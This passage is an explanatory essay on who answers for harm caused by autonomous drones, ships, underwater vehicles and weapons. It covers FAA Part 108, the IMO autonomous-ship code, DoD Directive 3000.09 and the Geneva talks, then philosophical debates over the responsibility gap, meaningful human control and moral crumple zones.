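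Part 108 as proposed also largely rules out manual control. A coordinator could command a drone to hold, change its route or land, but software would do the flying. Trevor Wischnewsky, the Flytrex pilot who brought a drone back when the wind rose, could probably still have ordered it to return under the proposal. He could not have used his training to fly it by hand if the software had handled the wind badly.

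This restriction makes sense because a coordinator who has not flown a drone for months may fly it poorly, and a company that does not allow manual control avoids the lever and mode mistakes that brought down the Predator B near Nogales. But it also means an override works only if its designers foresaw the problem and provided a suitable command. If none of the commands helps, it would be hard to blame the coordinator for the crash, and responsibility should move to the company and the manufacturer.

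Neither Part 107 nor Part 108 settles who pays an injured bystander, who would usually sue for negligence under state law. Part 107 lets the FAA fine a pilot or revoke the pilot's certificate, and Part 108 would also let it act against the company's permit or certificate. In a lawsuit, the company's staffing plans and maintenance records would probably matter more than what one coordinator did in the last few seconds before the accident.

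Part 108 is not yet law. The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and Congress set a deadline of 7 December for the rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that it was still under review. The FAA has not published the final text, so nobody outside the government can be sure whether it keeps the proposed restriction on manual control or the other proposals. Companies still rely on Part 107 and individual permissions.

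### The master of a crewless ship

The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships retains the traditional role of ship's master but allows the master to work from an office ashore. A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by a company that certifies ships, adds that a master who is not on board must be able to intervene. Shipping Telegraph reported that remote crew are also expected to be able to override the ship's systems.

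The requirement to be able to intervene matters because a master who could not do so would be responsible in little more than name. How early the master has to act depends on the ship. At 15 knots, a cargo ship covers about 460 metres a minute and may need a mile or more to stop. A master ashore who starts watching only when a collision alarm sounds could be too late to prevent the collision, even with a perfect communications link.

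The code applies to each automated or remote function separately, even if people on board handle the rest. A ship with engineers aboard and a navigator ashore would have to meet the code for its navigation. Before the ship sails this way, its owner needs a risk assessment, and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) has to approve it. According to DNV, flag states also certify the remote control centres. A centre that runs ships registered in Norway, Panama and Singapore would answer to three governments, which could disagree about how many ships one person may supervise.

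The code took effect on 1 July 2026. For now, it is voluntary and applies only to cargo ships. The IMO plans to gather experience with it, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring that version into force on 1 January 2032. DNV says 2032 is the earliest date and that the committee may revisit the timetable.

A voluntary code can still affect a court case. If a crewless ship hit a fishing boat, the boat's owner might point to the code as evidence of what a careful company would have done. However, the code does not set compensation. Courts generally divide the cost of a collision according to each ship's fault, and they have little experience judging whether a master 5,000 km away kept a proper lookout.

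### Vehicles under the sea

The autonomous-ship code covers surface ships, so it leaves out Autosub3, the Redwing glider and the Dive-XL. Older maritime law does not clearly cover them either. The international collision rules define a vessel as a craft used, or capable of being used, for transport on water. A glider that carries only its own sensors may not meet that definition, in which case the duties to keep a lookout and give way may not apply to it directly.

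Uncertainty about whether an unmanned craft is legally a vessel also affects who may pick it up. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea while a US survey ship was recovering it. The United States called the glider a vessel with sovereign immunity, which would protect it from seizure, and China called it an unidentified device. China returned it five days later, so no court had to decide which description was right.

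The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires underwater vehicles passing through another country's territorial sea to travel on the surface and show their flag. This rule suits crewed submarines, but a two-metre glider spends most of its journey under water and has no practical place to fly a flag. The convention also requires every ship to have a properly qualified master. If a glider is a ship, it is unclear whether the pilot sending it commands from Rutgers is its master.

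In practice, responsibility usually starts with the owner. Someone whose boat or fishing net is damaged by a research vehicle could bring an ordinary negligence claim against the owner, whose insurance would probably cover a successful one. Proving negligence would be difficult if the vehicle had been out of contact for hours and its only record sank with it. The risk procedure that the National Oceanography Centre adopted after losing Autosub2 would help, because it records who accepted the risk and why, but the law does not generally require owners to follow such a procedure.

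### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy. It excludes unarmed vehicles, mines and weapons that an operator guides manually throughout. It would therefore cover a Dive-XL that chose ships to torpedo, but not one that only maps the seabed.

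The directive's basic requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons to attack without further approval once someone has activated them, so a person need not approve every attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who mistakenly claimed that the directive always keeps a human operator in the loop. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy when it was revised, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

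Appropriate judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A naval gun with seconds to stop a missile leaves less time for human judgment than a drone that can circle for an hour. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats described this flexibility as deliberate. The drawback is that two officers could disagree completely about how much judgment a new weapon needs, and the phrase alone would not show which of them was right.

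The directive's more exact definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once activated is autonomous, even if a human on the loop can veto its attacks. The table applies these definitions to example weapons.

| Illustrative weapon | Category | Special senior review? |
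|---|---|---|
| A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked, even after losing contact | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that finds tanks but attacks only those its operator selects | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that attacks any tank of one model in an area unless its operator vetoes the attack | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Yes |
| The same drone without a veto | Autonomous | Yes |
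| A gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, with operator supervision | No, because of an exception for defence |

A weapon that needs the special review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before the military puts it into service. Each time, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense must approve the weapon, though one of the under secretaries is different in the second review. They check, among other things, that the weapon's design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

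These officials are in the loop for the decision to put the weapon into service, much as the Director of the National Oceanography Centre was for the decision to launch Autosub3. They approve a type of weapon for certain conditions and may never hear about a particular attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Other duties apply whether or not a weapon needs the special review. Its makers and testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. The display must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do, and operators need procedures for switching functions on and off. Military leaders must certify that operators have the training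 to exercise judgment.

Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and obey the law of war. Senior commanders must also keep it within its approved use. This last duty matters because software can often do more than policy permits. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can recognise targets and coordinate attacks, but that in 2023 the company's chief executive said the operator still had to make the final decision. A change in settings or orders could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon without changing how it looks.

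Just Security also gives the example of a commander who sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The directive rules out attacking every tank of a certain model as if they were one selected group, but its definitions do not settle whether the drones may hunt for the scattered tanks, or whether the commander's original choice still covers them. If the drones then hit civilians, the answer could determine whether an investigator looks first at the commander or at the people who approved and built the weapon.

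The directive is a department's internal policy, so it does not create a new crime or give victims a right to compensation. After an unlawful attack, military justice and the international law of war apply instead. A person who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime whatever weapon they use. A commander who knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to act may also be criminally responsible for those crimes. That rule is difficult to apply to a drone's mistake, because the drone is not a subordinate and it is possible that nobody intended the attack.

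### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to speed up military use of AI. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews of the directive. The memorandum also makes commanders personally accountable for some obligations, but the summary links that accountability to rules about censorship, ideological bias and surveillance, so it does not appear to create a new rule on who answers for an unlawful drone attack.

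In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline and warned that weaker testing could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily introduced weapon into causing such an incident, hoping that an American ally would then close its bases to US forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm.

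The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive had appeared publicly by 4 December, so the 2023 text remains the published policy. However, the Pentagon could have issued a restricted version or internal instructions.

Congress may write its own rule. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's approval of such rules. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include safeguards in the bill. A statute would be harder to change than a directive because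 the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

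The instrument would address how the existing law of war applies to these weapons. That law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These rules can be hard to follow with an autonomous weapon because the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. For example, a commander cannot easily judge whether an attack will cause disproportionate harm without knowing where it will happen.

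Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible text but left its legal status open. Their 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it, such as limiting what a weapon can target and where and how long it can operate. That standard does not require a person to approve every strike. Limits on area and time could keep an attack close to what the commander intended, as the boundaries on the survey drone's route did for its operator.

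The wording combines two positions. The United States has long preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise before an attack begins. Many other governments and campaigners have wanted "control", which suggests that someone can influence the weapon while it operates. Adding "context-appropriate" makes the phrase acceptable to both sides but postpones the argument about what a particular weapon needs.

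Supporters of a binding treaty include the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which helps war victims and promotes the laws of war. They argue that unpredictable weapons make existing rules harder to obey and that delaying a treaty puts civilians at risk. The UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

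Opponents of a treaty argue that the existing law of war is adequate. Anews reports that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The opponents' argument has some merit, because commanders who use autonomous weapons keep all their existing duties. But a general duty to take precautions leaves each military to decide how large an area its weapons may search and for how long. A treaty could set common limits on both and make violations easier to identify.

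In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty at the conference. This support has not decided the matter because the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most others want. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

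Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Governments similarly negotiated the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the convention. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, so this route might produce stricter rules that do not bind some of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

### Duties by role

The table lists the main duties in the laws and policies above. Each duty applies only in the place or setting named, and the legal consequences of any harm also depend on national law.

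| Role | Main duties before harm | What may follow after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a self-driving car | In Britain, stay fit to drive and respond to requests to take over | No prosecution for how the car drove itself; ordinary liability once the time to respond has ended |
| Remote supervisor of a road vehicle | In Germany, judge proposed manoeuvres, respond to warnings and switch the system off if necessary | A claim if the victim can prove carelessness, with insurance bought by the keeper; possible prosecution |
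| Remote drone pilot | In the US under Part 107, take final responsibility for the flight | Fines, loss of the pilot's certificate, a negligence claim |
| Operating company or keeper | In Britain, detect and respond to problems; in Germany, maintain the vehicle and provide supervision; under the proposed Part 108, manage the whole drone operation | Fines or loss of a licence; in Germany, liability without proof of fault |
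| Manufacturer or software developer | In Britain, as the authorised entity, keep the car safe and give regulators honest information | Fines, loss of authorisation, claims from insurers, prosecution for concealing safety information |
| Master of an autonomous cargo ship | Under the voluntary code, remain responsible and able to intervene, even from ashore | Liability under national and maritime law |
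| Owner of an undersea vehicle | Ordinary care; unclear how far the rules for ships apply | Usually a negligence claim, which may be hard to prove |
| Senior Pentagon official | Review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before service | No penalty in the directive itself |
| Military commander | Keep weapons within their approved use and the law of war | Discipline or prosecution, including for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes |
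| Military operator | Use the weapon with appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement | Discipline, or prosecution for an unlawful attack |

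## When a supervisor deserves blame

In Germany, a driverless vehicle's insurer has to pay an injured person even if the remote supervisor's mistake was understandable. Whether the supervisor deserves blame is a separate question. Blaming her means judging that she did wrong and that criticism, or even punishment, would be fair. Some philosophers argue that certain machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, which they call a responsibility gap.

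### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the best-known cases for it. Put together, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines act in ways that nobody involved could control or foresee.
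3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, some machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The operator is normally responsible for what such a machine does, because the manual describes its behavior and so lets the operator predict and control it. If a construction fault makes the machine behave differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

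He then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, choosing its route from stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. It falls into a hole again, but this time no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained after landing. Matthias adds that a supervisor cannot always close this gap in responsibility, because the machine may have better information than she does or act too fast for her to follow.

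The technician's accident did not involve a learning machine, so accidents without a culprit are not new. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such accidents more common, including in places where people can get hurt.

Sparrow gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the aircraft. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the risk, and the aircraft may since have learned to make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will.

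He also argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Respect for the enemy requires this, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

That conclusion does not apply to all autonomous weapons. Sparrow accepts that those of his time were like long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. On that view, a drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked does not create a responsibility gap.

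Sparrow thinks requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armed forces to drop the requirement eventually, because a person slows the weapon down and an enemy can attack the communications link. He also doubts that approval settles who is responsible if a computer has misidentified the target, as one did when a Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado.

### Replies to the argument

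The premise about foresight is the easiest to challenge, because people can deserve blame for a risk without knowing exactly what will go wrong. A driver who knowingly takes out a car with bad brakes can be blamed even though he cannot say whom he will hit. Suppose a company knows that its cars wrongly enter a closed lane once in every 10,000 trips, and that they make 400,000 trips a week. It cannot predict which cars will do this, but it should expect about 40 mistakes a week.

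Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not answer the question of responsibility. We cannot tell from the figure of 40 who is to blame for any one mistake, but it does show that the company chose to run the risk. We can then ask whether the benefits justified that risk and whether the company took reasonable precautions. If so, some of the remaining accidents may be nobody's fault, so the reply narrows the gap but does not close it.

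Commanders can also deserve blame for risks they accept. Sparrow considers this view and objects that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them. But the comparison also weakens his objection, since most people would strongly condemn an officer for sending children into battle, whatever the children then did. A commander may likewise deserve blame for using a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict.

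Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility among several people. This suits cases where a general approved the weapon, a colonel chose the area and a lieutenant launched it, because each can answer for their own decision without taking all the blame.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This would give victims' families someone to question, and it is fairer than choosing a culprit afterwards because the person has agreed to it. But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it, and the arrangement would do little for safety unless that person could also refuse to let the machines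 operate.

An organisation can be at fault even when no single employee has done anything very wrong. Suppose a company's engineers accept a rare steering error because they expect supervisors to catch it, and the staffing manager gives each supervisor more cars because the engineers have said that errors are rare. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but nobody checked them against each other. The company can explain what happened, apologise, compensate the victims and change its procedures. But blaming a company is not quite like blaming a person, because a company cannot feel guilt and its customers may end up paying its fines.

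Liability without blame can cover the cost of an accident, since an insurer can pay a victim whether or not anyone did wrong. Matthias makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is because he mostly discusses legal and moral responsibility together. But payment does not meet Sparrow's demand that someone be held responsible for a death.

### Tracking reasons and tracing people

Designers can also try to prevent a gap. Campaigners and diplomats were already calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define what it requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, people control their actions by being able to recognise reasons and act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and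 arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, the survey drone's operator has a good reason not to fly low over people. The drone meets the condition in this respect if it detects people below and climbs, but not if it stays at its planned height because its software detects only buildings.

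The tracing condition requires that the system's behavior be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A pilot who marks a truck as the target for a drone with terminal guidance may understand exactly how the drone works and accept responsibility for the attack. But if the soldiers in the truck surrender after the link fails, the drone cannot respond to their surrender, which is the best reason to stop. A delivery drone might avoid people very well using software that nobody at the company understands any longer. It would track the right reasons, but an investigator might be unable to trace its behaviour to a suitable person.

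On this account, having a person in the loop is not enough for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. That person affects the outcome but has too little information and too few options to control it. Someone with more power may still lack control if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or do not know what the system can do. Control does not require anyone to steer continuously, so a highly autonomous vehicle could in principle meet both conditions.

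The conditions are hard to apply because a vehicle may respond to some reasons and miss others, and the theory sets no threshold for how responsive it must be. A company could also be tempted by the phrase "at least one person" to nominate a junior supervisor. The requirement that this person understand the system offers some protection, provided somebody checks what the supervisor knows.

### Command instead of control

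Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that armed forces should replace meaningful human control with an approach closer to how officers already lead soldiers. Under "mission command", a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would treat an autonomous vehicle similarly. They argue that direct control depends on links an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed.

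They also reject the idea of a responsibility gap, arguing that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people decide to build, approve and send out a weapon.

Their own fictional example is a good way to test this claim. A commander sends a badly wounded soldier to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slow, well-hidden one, and a partly covered one between the two. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

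A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it starts the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

If the soldier had died because of the delay, there would be a chain of human decisions to examine. The commander set the limit but did not say what the vehicle should do if it got no reply. Engineers programmed it to relax its limits when it lost contact, and others certified it for the mission. If the commander knew about that programming, he accepted the risk. If the engineers knew and did not tell him, they deserve more of the blame. If everyone had prepared carefully and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, there might be nobody in the chain who deserved blame. The commander's late approval would not change this, because it gave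 him no control over the decision to set off on the detour.

A chain of decisions also put Matthias's technician in charge of a vehicle on Mars. Investigators can use such a chain to identify whom to question, but to show that someone deserves blame, they also need to establish what each person knew and could have done. The tracing condition requires more than the existence of a chain, because there must also be a person who understood the system.

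The two proposals conflict partly because they define control differently. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which is much narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition. A commander who sets sensible limits, knows how the vehicle interprets them and knows what it will do without contact could satisfy both proposals. Hepworth and colleagues also want the military unit as a whole to be held accountable. That fits the way people and machines share the work, but it could make it easier for each member to blame somebody else.

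### The moral crumple zone

The responsibility gap is a worry about having nobody to blame, but in practice people may blame somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

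Elish studied well-known accidents and how the media covered them. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. Operators who relied on the light misunderstood the state of the reactor. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and its autopilot switched off. The pilots mishandled the aircraft and it crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but an account of only those mistakes leaves out the misleading light and the autopilot that suddenly left the pilots with a difficult task.

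An operator is in a moral crumple zone only if she gets more blame than her control justifies. Uber's safety driver in Tempe is a mixed case, because both her distraction and her employer's weak safeguards contributed to the crash.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe a similar position for drivers of partly automated cars, who remain responsible for the car without getting the information, training or control they need. Advertising that makes a system sound more autonomous than it is makes this worse, because drivers trust the system too much and the manufacturer can still blame them after a crash. The phrase "human in the loop" can be misused in the same way. Wilson and colleagues cite an argument that a promise of human oversight can help public agencies adopt flawed software and avoid accountability for the harm it does.

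Experiments suggest that ordinary people tend to blame the human. In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and others asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control, and the main driver made a mistake that the second failed to correct, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame.

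A 2022 study by Niek Beckers and others, cited by Mukherjee and colleagues, asked people to divide responsibility for a partly automated car's crash between the driver, the car and its manufacturer. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. This is close to what Elish describes. Explaining the driver's difficulty may therefore not be enough to change people's minds about who is to blame.

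These experiments used short, imaginary cases, and a jury would hear far more evidence. They also measure whom people blame rather than who deserves blame. They are still a reason to distrust a quick judgement against whoever was nearest to the controls.

### Four questions about a supervisor

Baum and Laux note that a person in the right position to oversee a system also needs the capacity, information and authority to do it well. The following test turns this into four questions and adds time:

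- **Information:** Did she know that she needed to act, or would she have known if she had taken reasonable care?
- **Time:** Could an ordinary trained person have understood the problem and responded?
- **Means:** Did she have a working command that would have helped?
- **Authority:** Could she use it without waiting for permission or risking punishment?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the supervisor usually has an excuse, unless she caused the problem herself, for example by muting an alarm or watching television. The table applies the questions to three invented supervisors.

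| | Ignored a clear alarm | Had two seconds | Watched twenty vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Only at the last moment | On a screen she may not have been looking at |
| Time | Yes, 90 seconds | No | Enough for one problem, but perhaps not for two at once |
| Means | Yes, a command to land | A brake command that would arrive too late | Yes, once she notices the problem |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | She can stop a vehicle but cannot reduce her workload |
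| Does she deserve blame? | Yes | No | Probably not |

A supervisor was looking after one delivery drone when a message told her that its battery was failing and that it should land at a marked site within 90 seconds. She read the message but went on chatting to a colleague, and the drone fell on a parked car. She deserves blame because she could easily have prevented the damage. The judgement would be less clear if the system had produced 100 false alarms for every real one, or if her manager had reprimanded her for earlier landings. The company would then share the blame for teaching her to ignore warnings. Even if the alarm was good, the drone's designers should explain why it did not land by itself when nobody responded.

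The supervisor with two seconds was watching a car travelling at 15 metres a second when an obstacle appeared 30 metres ahead. At the braking rate used in the earlier illustrative time budget, the car needed 18.75 metres to stop, so braking had to begin within 11.25 metres, or 0.75 seconds. Delays in the video link, the command link and the brakes used up all of that time, so she would have had to decide instantly. She does not deserve blame for failing, or even for pressing the wrong button in a panic. The people who relied on her to stop the car are answerable, including the engineers who counted her override as a safeguard and the managers who approved that speed. A regulator who accepted the arrangement without asking for the delay figures should answer for that too. The supervisor would deserve blame if the obstacle had been visible for ten seconds and she had been asleep.

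The supervisor with twenty vehicles is harder to judge. Suppose she looks at each video feed for three seconds in turn, and so returns to each once a minute. If one vehicle develops a fault that causes a crash 20 seconds later, and no alarm sounds, about two times in three she will not see that feed before the crash. An investigator who replays only that vehicle's video will see an obvious problem and may wonder how she missed it. A fairer investigation would replay all twenty feeds to show what else she was dealing with.

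The supervisor would deserve some blame if she had ignored the company's limit and taken on extra vehicles to earn a bonus. If she had accepted the shift she was given, the manager who set the workload deserves more of the blame, especially if supervisors had complained or tests had shown that they lost track of the vehicles. Senior managers are also responsible if they rewarded that manager for cutting staff without checking the effect on safety. The supervisor should report a workload she knows to be dangerous, but that duty means little if she would lose her job for doing so.
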